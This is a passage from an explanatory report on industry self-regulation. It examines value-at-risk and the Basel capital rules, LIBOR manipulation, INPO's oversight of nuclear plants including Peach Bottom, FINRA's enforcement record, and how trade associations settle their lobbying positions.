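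The study urged dealers to value their positions every day at market prices and to measure their risk with value-at-risk. American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market, study says* reports that only four of the study's 24 recommendations were for regulators, and that it concluded derivatives did not appreciably increase the danger to the financial system as a whole. FX Markets' *Group Of Thirty Derivatives Report Urges Self-Regulation By Market* contrasts this conclusion with warnings from the Bank of England earlier that year. Much of the advice was good. According to American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry*, a senior US bank regulator still called the study "a very solid template" five years later.

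In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its own method, RiskMetrics, and gave away the daily data needed to use it. The method updates its estimate of volatility σ from the previous day's return r:

σ<sub>t</sub>² = 0.94σ<sub>t−1</sub>² + 0.06r<sub>t−1</sub>².

J.P. Morgan's method gives recent days the most weight, so one fall of about 7% doubles an estimated volatility of 1%. The bank probably lost little by sharing the method, since banks compete more on what they trade than on how they add up risk. The managers in Nanchang also shared tips freely when doing so could not strengthen a rival's business.

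In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the richest countries, agreed on a common capital rule. The rule required each bank to hold capital worth 8% of its assets, weighted by type of borrower, but ignored losses from changes in market prices. *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall, 2009) describes how the Committee tried to fill this gap in 1993 with one standard calculation for every bank. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of large banks, objected that this gave banks no reason to improve their own models. The Group of Thirty argued for value-at-risk. According to GlobalCapital's *Value-at-Risk Methodologies*, so did the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade association.

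The Committee accepted banks' own models in April 1995 and wrote them into an amendment in January 1996. A bank had to calculate a ten-day 99% value-at-risk from at least a year of data, and hold capital of at least three times the recent average. For the $100 million of shares above, that comes to about $22 million. A bank whose daily losses exceeded its estimate too often had to use a higher multiplier.

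Banks that shared a method still got different answers. When the Committee had banks run their models on the same trading portfolio, the results were "quite disparate", even after it allowed for the obvious differences between the models.

### When every bank sells at once

Suppose ten banks each hold $100 million of the same shares, and each limits its one-day value-at-risk to $2.33 million. If measured volatility doubles to 2%, each bank's value-at-risk rises to about $4.7 million, and it must sell half its shares to get back within the limit. One bank could probably sell $50 million without much effect on the price, but the ten banks together have to sell $500 million at the same time.

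If their sales push the price down by 5%, each bank's remaining shares are worth $47.5 million, and J.P. Morgan's formula raises the estimated volatility to about 2.3%. At that volatility, each bank's limit allows it to hold only $43.6 million, so it must sell another $3.9 million. The banks' combined sales have made the shares riskier, even though each bank followed a sensible rule.

The reverse happens in calm markets, when measured volatility falls and the same limit allows larger positions. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, a chapter on how financial firms' own trading creates risk, argues that the extra buying keeps volatility low for a while but makes the eventual extreme losses bigger. Ten banks reporting low risk are then hardly more reassuring than one, because their errors overlap, as the solvent makers' errors did when they all relied on one animal study.

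### The warnings

Several economists described this danger years before the 2008 financial crisis. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argued that market data depend on how traders behave. A year later, in a formal response to the Basel Committee's plans for a new accord, he and six colleagues urged the committee to reconsider before it was too late. They argued that, unlike a weather forecast, a bank's forecast of volatility can affect what it predicts, because the bank may respond by selling, which adds to the volatility.

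Daníelsson and his colleagues gave two examples of what happens when everyone makes the same trade. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as banks and hedge funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to get out. In the stock market crash of 1987, many institutions were trying to protect themselves with the same strategy of selling futures. Neither example shows that capital rules were the cause, so for that they relied on simulations. In these, value-at-risk rules kept bolder firms from buying when prices fell, and some markets collapsed that would have survived without the rules.

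Avinash Persaud, then at the bank State Street, made the case more plainly in 2000 in *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*. He imagined banks that own both Korean property and British technology shares. Bad news about the technology shares pushes the banks over their limits, and they sell both. The two markets now fall together, although they have little to do with each other, and the higher correlation pushes other banks over their limits too. He concluded that a limit works well if one or two banks use it but adds to the danger if all of them do. His essay won first prize in an IIF competition. In the same year, an IIF committee was urging the Basel Committee to let banks use their own ratings of borrowers to set their capital. The IIF therefore knew of the warning, although the prize does not show that its members took it seriously.

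The models had also performed poorly. When Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, Bankers Trust lost more than its one-day 99% value-at-risk on five days in a single quarter. If the estimate had been right and the days independent, the chance of this would have been about one in 2,000. Lall found no sign that anyone on the Committee questioned the models when it began drafting Basel II the following year.

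### What the crisis showed

In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that the firm had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If price moves followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. Some of Goldman's funds were following strategies much like those of other funds, and they were all selling at the same time.

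The crisis discredited the assumption that losses in a few calm years are a good guide to losses in a bad one. It is weaker evidence for the argument about shared models. Banks had bought similar mortgage securities, so they would have lost money together even if each had measured its risk differently. Their forced sales made the losses worse, but it is hard to say how much of the selling came from value-at-risk limits and how much from lenders who wanted their money back.

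Lall also blames Basel II for encouraging banks to take more risk. In the roughly three years after the Committee published it in 2004, the stock of American asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, grew from 7% of national output to 18%. One investment banker told Lall that his firm had been adapting to the accord since its publication. But the accord had no legal force in Europe until 2007 and none in the United States when the crisis began, and low interest rates were also contributing to the growth.

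In June 2007, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock began using its own risk models under Basel II, and its risk-weighted assets almost halved. Its chief executive said this left surplus capital that the bank could pay out to shareholders. Northern Rock collapsed that September because investors had stopped lending to it, and its capital was only about 2% of its total assets, too little to reassure them.

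### Did the banks capture their regulators?

Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. Lall argues that large banks captured the Basel Committee by getting involved first. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee during the Basel II talks, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was close to the head of the IIF. The IIF's working groups helped draft parts of the accord. Small banks learned what was happening only after the main choices had been made. An official at an American community bank association told Lall, "We didn't get involved until quite a late stage."

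Lall compares what the Committee first proposed with what it finally adopted:

| Subject | First proposal | Who lobbied | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk | One standard calculation | IIF | Banks' own value-at-risk models |
| Loans | Ratings from outside agencies | IIF | Large banks' own ratings allowed |
| Credit derivatives | An extra capital charge | ISDA | No extra charge |
| Top-rated securitised loans | A 20% risk weight | Securitisation forums, IIF | A 7% weight for banks using their own models |

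The last change cut the capital a bank needed for $100 million of the securities from $1.6 million to $560,000. In a 2006 study, the Committee forecast that capital requirements would fall by 7.1% to 26.7% for banks using the most advanced approach and rise by 1.7% for banks using the standard one.

Drawing on archives and interviews with participants, Young found in *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012) that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but did not always influence it, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), examined international lobbying campaigns and campaigns in five countries. Their success depended on a fragile combination of conditions, particularly whether businesses disagreed with one another.

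The industry won in all four of Lall's cases, so the cases cannot show how often it lost. Still, these rules were important, and the banks may have won the arguments that mattered most while losing many smaller ones. Regulators also had their own reasons to change the rules. Under the 1988 accord, a loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as an ordinary customer's overdraft, and banks exploited such mismatches between risk and capital by moving into the riskier assets in each category.

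A former Committee member told Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book." The member also said that the industry had convinced the regulators, which suggests they were persuaded more than pressured. *Banking on Public Power*, an essay from the campaigning research institute TNI, argues that policymakers helped build up the IIF and chose it as their main partner.

Banks ran their own trading desks with value-at-risk, and they lost money when it failed. Citibank alone wrote off $42 billion of assets linked to subprime mortgages. Unlike the tobacco companies' private papers, this evidence suggests that the banks sincerely shared a mistake, though the lower capital requirements gave them little reason to look for it.

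### The rules in 2026

After the crisis, the Basel Committee decided to replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For the $100 million of shares, expected shortfall is $2.34 million if returns are normal, almost the same as value-at-risk. But expected shortfall rises if there is a small chance of a $100 million loss, which value-at-risk can miss. Banks must also base the calculation on a period of severe stress, so their capital requirements should rise less when markets become volatile. Banks still share a measure, but it should not make them all sell as quickly.

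The Committee finished these rules in 2019, but the largest financial centres have not fully applied them. The European Union postponed them twice. On 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted a legal act that would apply them from 1 January 2027, with a multiplier to offset the increase in required capital for three years. Parliament and the member states had up to six months to object. The Commission justified the act by the delays elsewhere (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). AFME (2026), the association of Europe's investment banks, welcomed the multiplier the same day.

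Britain will introduce most of the rules in January 2027, but the Bank of England has delayed those for internal models until 2028, partly to see what other countries do. Until then, banks may keep using the models regulators have already approved, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026).

US regulators withdrew their 2023 plan and issued a new one in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds* (Bautzer, 2026) reports ISDA's estimate that the new plan reduced the capital impact on banks using internal models by 59%, and that ISDA was pressing for further changes. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rules soon but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal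 Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

International associations are well placed to benefit from this, since a bank in London can point to delays in New York and a bank in Paris can point to delays in both cities. The 1988 accord began with the same kind of complaint, when American banks said that their Japanese rivals needed to hold less capital.

### A contract that limited losses and a rate that few people checked

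Banks have also used their associations to reduce risk. ISDA wrote a standard contract for derivatives, first published in 1987, that lets two firms combine all their trades into one debt if either fails. Suppose Bank B owes Bank A $60 million on one trade, and A owes B $50 million on another. B goes bankrupt and can pay its creditors 40 cents on the dollar. If B's liquidator treats the trades separately, A must pay the full $50 million but receives only $24 million of the $60 million it is owed, so it loses $36 million. Under the ISDA contract, B owes A $10 million and pays $4 million, so A loses $6 million.

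Netting shifts the $30 million difference to B's other creditors, but it makes one dealer's failure less likely to bankrupt another. It also avoids the problems that weakened the chemical industry's code, because a bank that does not sign gets no protection, and courts enforce the contract, so the association does not have to punish anyone. ISDA lobbied for laws that made netting reliable in bankruptcy, and many countries passed them.

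ISDA then used this success to argue for less regulation. In 2001 it persuaded the Basel Committee to drop the extra charge for credit derivatives, saying that past losses had been minimal and the contracts were enforceable. Even if both points were true, they did not show that banks had enough capital for a crisis.

The British Bankers' Association ran the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, from 1986. Each day, every bank on a panel reported the interest rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks, and LIBOR was the average of the middle half of these rates. Contracts with a face value of more than $300 trillion came to depend on LIBOR, and investors used it to judge how nervous banks were about lending to one another.

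One bank could still move LIBOR even though the highest and lowest reports were dropped. Suppose 16 banks report rates from 5.01% to 5.16%, a hundredth of a percentage point apart. LIBOR is the average of the middle eight, 5.085%. If the bank that reported 5.12% reports 5.00% instead, the average falls to 5.075%. A bank that pays LIBOR on $100 billion of contracts would save $2.5 million on one quarterly payment.

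The association's checks were weak. Banks did not have to base their answers on real loans, and the banks that reported the rates belonged to the association that supervised the reporting. In 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million to settle with British and American authorities. Its traders had asked colleagues to adjust the bank's answers to suit the traders' positions, and during the crisis the bank had reported low rates to look healthier. Averaging could not correct the low rates, because in a crisis every bank on the panel has the same reason to look healthy.

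Britain took LIBOR away from the association, and a new administrator took over in 2014. The last panel for dollar rates closed in June 2023. The main replacement in the United States is a rate that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans, so a bank would have to trade at a loss to move the rate.

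## When have industry bodies enforced real safety rules?

The American chemical association said it had expelled nobody over its safety code, and the British Bankers' Association did little to check the interest rates that banks reported. Two industry-funded bodies supervise their industries much more closely. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's rules protect savings rather than lives, but few industry bodies have punished so many of their own members.

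### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and still fund it through dues. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), former INPO head Ellis credits the leadership of Duke Power executive W. S. Lee and an ultimatum that every nuclear utility had to join.

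INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experts on loan from other utilities, who take home what they learn. By 2010 some 13,000 people had taken part, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The industry helped to write the standards, and Ellis likens them to an open-book quiz. In the 1980s INPO graded the plant after the visit, with 5 the worst grade, and explained its findings to the utility's chief executive in person.

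At a closed session of INPO's yearly conference, the chief executives also see how they rank, from best to worst (Reliabilityweb, *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first long study of INPO, treats it as a surprising success for "communitarian regulation", in which members of a close group hold one another to shared standards.

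A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, argues that a plant outside it could hardly get insurance. Devanney also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that in effect makes reactor owners insure one another against a serious accident. An accident at one reactor could therefore damage the other owners' reputations, as an accident at a chemical plant could, and also require them to pay.

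In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some utilities to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems. It has no legal power to close a plant; that power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The NRC checks whether a plant obeys the law, while INPO looks for the best practice in the industry. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a conference session, a senior NRC official recalls that INPO sometimes noticed worsening performance at plants that still met every legal requirement.

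### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

King and Lenox, who studied the chemical industry's code, wrote that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice passed its own findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If utilities expected INPO to do this, they would take its private warnings far more seriously. The best-documented case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant operated by Philadelphia Electric, because Austin (1988), then the utility's president, forwarded INPO's 12-page account of the plant's history to the NRC.

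| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its worst grade, 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| Late 1986 | The utility hires six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional |
| March 1987 | The NRC shuts the plant after the engineers report operators sleeping on shift |
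| September 1987 | INPO lowers the grade to 5 again |
| January 1988 | INPO's president, Zack Pate, writes to the utility's board |

INPO's usual methods had failed for more than two years. Pate had written to the chief executive and met him privately. The insurer had required the utility to share INPO's evaluations since November 1984, so it had access to the bad grades. The NRC had criticised the plant's management in June 1986. But neither INPO nor the NRC seems to have known about the sleeping until the engineers reported it. The utility's inquiry later found allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the months before the shutdown, but a team that visits once a year is unlikely to see that for itself.

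Pate thought that the operators' resentment of the engineers probably made their behaviour worse. He advised the utility to minimise checks that bypassed its ordinary managers. His worry was reasonable, since managers may stop feeling responsible when several other groups are watching their staff. But it was the outsiders in the control room who told the regulator, after the utility's management failed to act on their reports.

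INPO became much tougher after the shutdown. In December 1987 Pate insisted on seeing the utility's interview records, a stack seven inches thick. At least one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. In his letter to the board, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he mainly blamed head office, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. He asked the utility to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

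Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January 1988, with a covering letter saying that Pate had raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, and the chairman retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, attributes both departures to INPO's report. INPO's findings therefore reached the regulator through the utility, ten months after the NRC had closed the plant. A second occasion is harder to trace, so King and Lenox's "twice" remains unconfirmed.

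### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. Ellis told the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year at each reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

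Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO. Economists compared members with non-members in the chemical industry, but they can't do that here because every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO. The government also introduced many safety reforms after Three Mile Island, including a separate enforcement office at the NRC.

Utilities had a strong financial motive as well. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power all year produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Raising its output from 63% to 91% of that maximum adds about 2.45 million megawatt-hours a year, which would bring in about $74 million at an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour. Chemical companies often had no such motive to cut their routine emissions.

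Output, shutdowns and radiation doses also do not directly measure the chance of a meltdown. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes a critic who said the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. No American reactor has melted down in the 30 years since the report came out. But if the estimate was right and the risk stayed the same, the chance of such a clean record would still be

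0.5<sup>30/20</sup> ≈ 35%.

The record is encouraging, but good luck could explain it almost as easily as a large fall in the risk.

POGO mainly complained that the NRC had given in to the industry. It quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that will cut its baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%, and gave the industry's sustained performance as one reason. At least two resident inspectors will remain at each operating plant.

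An NRC official defended the inspection cuts by saying that inspections in areas such as security and radiation protection found few problems. That could mean the plants no longer need so much inspection, or that they are careful because they expect it. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* also quotes Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, who recalled that self-inspections at Japan's Fukushima plant had overlooked safety problems before the 2011 disaster.

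### FINRA's power to fine and expel

FINRA's authority comes from a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act, which let associations of brokers regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its members. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker cannot escape a penalty by resigning from the association, the way a chemical company could. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

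FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives its record for five years:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

Over the five years, FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people from working for its members. These penalties probably deter more than its ordinary fines do. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, whose analysis ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports, counted 431 disciplinary actions and $75 million in fines in 2025, or about $174,000 per case. Suppose a broker makes $500,000 by selling customers unsuitable investments and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. If FINRA makes the firm repay its customers and pay an average fine, its expected loss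 is

(500,000 + 174,000) ÷ 5 ≈ $135,000,

so breaking the rule still pays. If FINRA would instead expel the firm from a business worth $5 million, the expected loss is $1 million.

Managers of small firms have long complained privately that FINRA picks on businesses without the means to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). FINRA also keeps the money from its fines, which could give it a reason to impose more of them. In its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA says that it sets no target for fines, budgets as if it will collect none, and may spend the money only on a short list of purposes, such as new technology and training.

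Eversheds Sutherland counted 22% fewer FINRA cases in 2025, although total fines rose. In Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*, one of the firm's lawyers said FINRA seemed to prefer correcting less serious violations to punishing them, which may make some wonder whether it is becoming too lenient. The article also notes that the number of brokerage firms is shrinking and that customers complain less when the stock market is rising. The drop in cases therefore does not show whether brokers are behaving better.

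A federal court has also limited FINRA's power to expel firms. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure, argued that the government cannot give a private body such power without enough supervision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit unanimously barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision, but the judges split two to one over FINRA's wider authority (Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024)). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025. Shumaker's *The Supreme Court Declines to Address Challenges to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings* reports that FINRA asked for a rule change the same day to protect itself from similar challenges. Private bodies seem to have a greater need for a government agency to review their penalties when those penalties are more severe.

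### What makes self-regulation work?

Some communities punish cheats without help from the state. In parts of New England, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) contrasts them with companies, which cannot legally destroy a rival's property and can usually leave a voluntary scheme to avoid its penalties. Lenox therefore stresses explicit sanctions, and calls the threat of new laws the most obvious pressure on firms to regulate themselves.

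In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who wrote about the chemical industry with Lenox, also puts sanctions first. He adds clear and impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Research on collective action suggests a small number of firms as a further condition, because each member then notices what the others do and has more to lose if the scheme collapses.

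| Condition | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Outside threat | The NRC can close a plant, and one accident can turn the public against them all | The SEC supervises it and can overrule it |
| Impartial checks | Its own staff and experts from other utilities, under a board of utility executives | Its own examiners, under a board with industry and public members |
| Sanctions | Rankings, insurance costs and, rarely, an appeal to the regulator | Fines, bars and expulsion |
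| Few firms | 26 utilities in 2010 | More than 3,000 firms |
| Forum for revising rules | Members help to write the standards | Members comment on rules, and the SEC approves them |

INPO and FINRA both face an outside threat and can punish members, whereas Responsible Care began without real penalties or outside checks. FINRA does not meet the condition of having few firms, so a large membership does not rule out enforcement when the law requires firms to join. Neither body's checks are fully impartial. INPO's board consists entirely of utility executives, and Ellis counted INPO's independence from that board among the reasons for its success. A forum for revising rules can help an industry learn, but firms can also use it to make enforcement easier on themselves. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that FINRA seems open to outside proposals that would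 give firms more chances to defend themselves early and make it easier to get credit for cooperating.

Two successes and one disappointment are a weak test of the five conditions, and too few to show which matters most. The test is also partly circular. Lenox cites Rees's study of nuclear power as an example of successful self-regulation, so the conditions come partly from the case they are supposed to explain.

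### Could INPO's approach work among direct rivals?

Ellis subtitled his 2015 talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" He answered that nuclear utilities had advantages few industries share. Most sold electricity in their own regions, so they competed less than other firms. They used essentially identical technology, had no trade secrets to protect and had all lived through the same crisis. An engineer from one utility could therefore spend days inside another's plant without threatening anyone's sales. Direct rivals, like the competing managers in Nanchang, have more reason to withhold information from each other.

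The commission on the Gulf oil spill held INPO up as a model for a private body that would set and enforce standards for oil and gas companies, and also pointed to Responsible Care. It titled its chapter on the industry's safety culture "Safety is not proprietary". Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission wanted such a body only as "an important supplement to government oversight". The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) notes a resemblance between the nuclear and oil industries' problems but also significant differences.

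FINRA punishes brokers even though they compete directly for customers. Unlike INPO, it employs its own examiners instead of relying on staff on loan from competitors. The law keeps its members from leaving, and most of its rules concern sales and records, so members do not have to teach one another anything valuable. FINRA is therefore better evidence that an industry body can enforce rules among rivals than that rivals will help each other become safer.

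Another objection to INPO is its secrecy. Ellis lists confidentiality among the features that make its inspections work, because managers can hear harsh criticism without defending themselves in public. But confidentiality also kept that criticism from people living near Peach Bottom. INPO gave the plant its worst grade in December 1985, and Pate's letter appeared in the press only in early 1988. That September the governor of Pennsylvania ordered the utility and INPO to release their files. The utility appealed, and the state negotiated access in February 1989.

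Robert Willard, INPO's president, told the 2026 conference that INPO had not been very transparent with the NRC 13 years earlier but now shared much more of its view of the industry's performance. INPO still does not publish its grades, whereas FINRA lets any investor look up a broker's disciplinary history online. An industry might combine the two approaches by keeping inspectors' conversations private and publishing the results, although managers might then be less frank. At Peach Bottom, the utility did not correct its problems despite more than two years of private criticism, and its leaders left only after INPO's criticism had reached the NRC.

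## Whose view does an association lobby for?

The nuclear industry's institute evaluates its own members, whereas most trade associations speak to governments on their members' behalf. A much smaller group often shapes the position paper of an association of 200 companies, and some members may privately want something else, but the paper reads as if all 200 had agreed to it.

### How an association settles on a position

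Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson (2015), in *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy*, interviewed ten people, including association staff, campaigners and a utility company's representative. Many associations hand a new proposal to a working group, often open to any member, and then consult members on the wording. One association aimed for near-unanimity, and its position papers nearly always carried a footnote naming a member that disagreed.

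When a trade association looks for wording that no member will veto, the result favours the members with the most to lose. Suppose the law lets workers breathe solvent vapour at up to 80 parts per million, and a regulator proposes a lower limit. The lowest limits that five solvent makers could meet are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. Under majority rule, their association could support a limit of 50, which three of them can meet. If every member has a veto, it cannot support anything below 80, so it takes the position of the firm with the worst equipment and opposes any reduction.

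*US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (Meager, 2024) reports the same complaint about climate policy. Meager's sources said that influential fossil fuel companies, whose survival may depend on the outcome, force a "lowest common denominator" on everyone else. One campaigner told Fagan-Watson's team that associations mainly try to prevent things from happening.

Large companies also have more staff to send to associations. Many keep offices in Brussels, while smaller firms struggle even to follow what their national association says. One campaigner said that energy-intensive companies supplied most of the experts in the group that drafted climate and energy positions for BusinessEurope, a general business federation, and that some of those experts had served for years.

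Money can also affect whose view an association lobbies for. Egerod and colleagues found that in the typical association, the highest rate of dues is nearly four times the lowest, and that the gap is wider in associations with bigger budgets. They also found that when a company that lobbies joined an association's board, the association became more likely to lobby too, but only if a few firms dominated its governance. Most associations replace a majority of their board within four years.

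Members can also lose any say in an association's lobbying. Egerod and colleagues describe how the Financial Services Roundtable, an elite American lobby, changed its rules in December 2017 so that only Visa, Mastercard and banks with assets of $25 billion or more could belong. The change forced out 37 firms, including State Farm, an insurer whose chief executive was about to become the Roundtable's chairman. The group soon merged into a new association, the Bank Policy Institute.

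### Why dissenters stay quiet

A company can disagree with its association in public. In 2013 and 2014 Shell told CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, that its views only partly matched those of FuelsEurope, the refiners' association. FuelsEurope saw no need for an EU plan to delay sales of carbon permits. Shell left an American refiners' association over climate policy in 2019, but Trellis' *Political heavyweight or yesterday's voice* notes that most companies that disagree stay and argue from inside, which often makes the association's message unclear. Sustainability executives told Meager that the mismatch can be "devastating", but membership brings too many other benefits to give up.

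In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos examined why some American oil and gas companies hesitated between 2014 and 2021 to openly support federal limits on methane leaks, even when they wanted them. If a company breaks ranks on methane, its peers may stop listening to it on other subjects. One executive did not want to let "one issue compromise your ability to affect other issues". Some also worried that open support might produce a stricter rule than they wanted.

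The companies that favoured limits shared a reputation with the rest of the industry (a reputation commons), and they thought government rules would repair it by forcing the worst operators to improve. Drahos argues that such companies are most likely to speak up when they can meet a rule cheaply and when investors or campaigners press them hard. Even opponents may accept a rule once it looks inevitable, because governments listen more to firms that accept the principle and want to discuss the details.

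Other members keep quiet because they agree with their association but would rather not say so. When the European Union began to debate stricter limits on exhaust fumes in 2020, Volkswagen opposed them through the German and European carmakers' associations and made no public statement of its own. A year later, the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines. Volkswagen had ambitious plans for electric cars by then, and it argued for strict carbon targets in its own name.

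### Greener alone than together

InfluenceMap, a campaigning research group, scores the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies, and of their associations, from 0 to 100. A political scientist used these scores to test whether companies hide behind their associations. If they do, the gap between a company's score and its associations' should be wider where shoppers can punish the company. About 38% of the companies sold to consumers who could easily switch to a competitor. These companies outscored their associations by about seven points more than other companies did, and by about five points more than other companies in the same sector did.

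| Estimated share of cases | Firms that sell to consumers | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| The firm was greener than its associations when both took a position | 72% | 63% |
| The firm was silent while its associations took a climate-unfriendly position | 33.5% | 26% |
| The firm was silent while its associations took a climate-friendly position | 4% | 10.5% |

Any association that looks for wording no member will veto could end up less green than its average member. That does not easily explain why the gap is wider for companies that risk losing customers, or why those companies go quiet mainly when the association's position is unpopular. However, InfluenceMap captures only lobbying that becomes public, and companies that sell to consumers may differ from others in ways the comparison did not account for.

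The same researcher then asked about 3,600 people in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands to choose between flights on two airlines. Some first read that one airline had lobbied against climate policy, and they were 28 percentage points more likely to choose the other. People who read only that an airline association had done so did not change their choice of airline and were no more likely to take the train. Real travellers would react less strongly than people answering a survey minutes after reading about lobbying, but the contrast explains why a company might prefer to lobby through its association.

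The food industry divided the work in a similar way. Dekker (2015), in *How food and beverage companies are shaping public conversation on obesity*, interviewed Laura Nixon, who led a study of what the industry's spokespeople told the American news media between 2000 and 2012. Companies almost never criticised a proposed public health policy directly. They pointed to their own voluntary programmes and implied that laws were unnecessary, while trade associations and industry-funded non-profits attacked the proposals openly. Nixon suggested that the companies may have been protecting their brands.

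The pattern is weaker in Portugal. *Reputation, Co-Regulation, and "Soft Capture"*, a study of 25 food companies and associations in 2022 and 2023, classified 534 examples of how they framed the issues. Of these, 421 presented the industry as a good actor. Only three rejected laws that would apply to the whole population, and all three came from the industry's federation. Three statements are weak evidence, and the federation also mostly praised the industry. AI developers also lobby both in their own names and through trade groups.

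### What members gain

Companies also join associations for reasons other than lobbying. Hoberg and Neretina wanted to know whether associations make companies more profitable or whether profitable companies join associations. They used the fact that executives hear about associations from people they know. A company is more likely to join associations if its directors share boards, former employers, universities or clubs with directors in other industries whose companies belong to many associations. Those other companies' memberships should not otherwise affect its profits. As a second test, they used the memberships of companies of similar size within 100 miles, again from other industries.

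Each extra membership raised a company's annual operating return on assets by about 1.3 percentage points by the first method and about 1.7 by the second, compared with an average return of 6.3%. Members also became more productive, spent more on research and had steadier earnings. These gains look too large to come from the memberships alone. For a company with $1 billion in assets, 1.3 points is $13 million a year, while dues come to a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Well-connected directors may bring other advantages, although the results held after controlling for the number of connections.

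Higher profits could come from better management or from weaker competition, so Hoberg and Neretina looked for signs of both. In supermarket data covering about 330 firms, prices rose with membership under the first method, but the statistical evidence was weak. They found no clear effect with the second method. They then looked at where rivals do business, because an association's training and market reports should lead competitors into the same promising states, while a quiet deal to divide the country should keep them apart.

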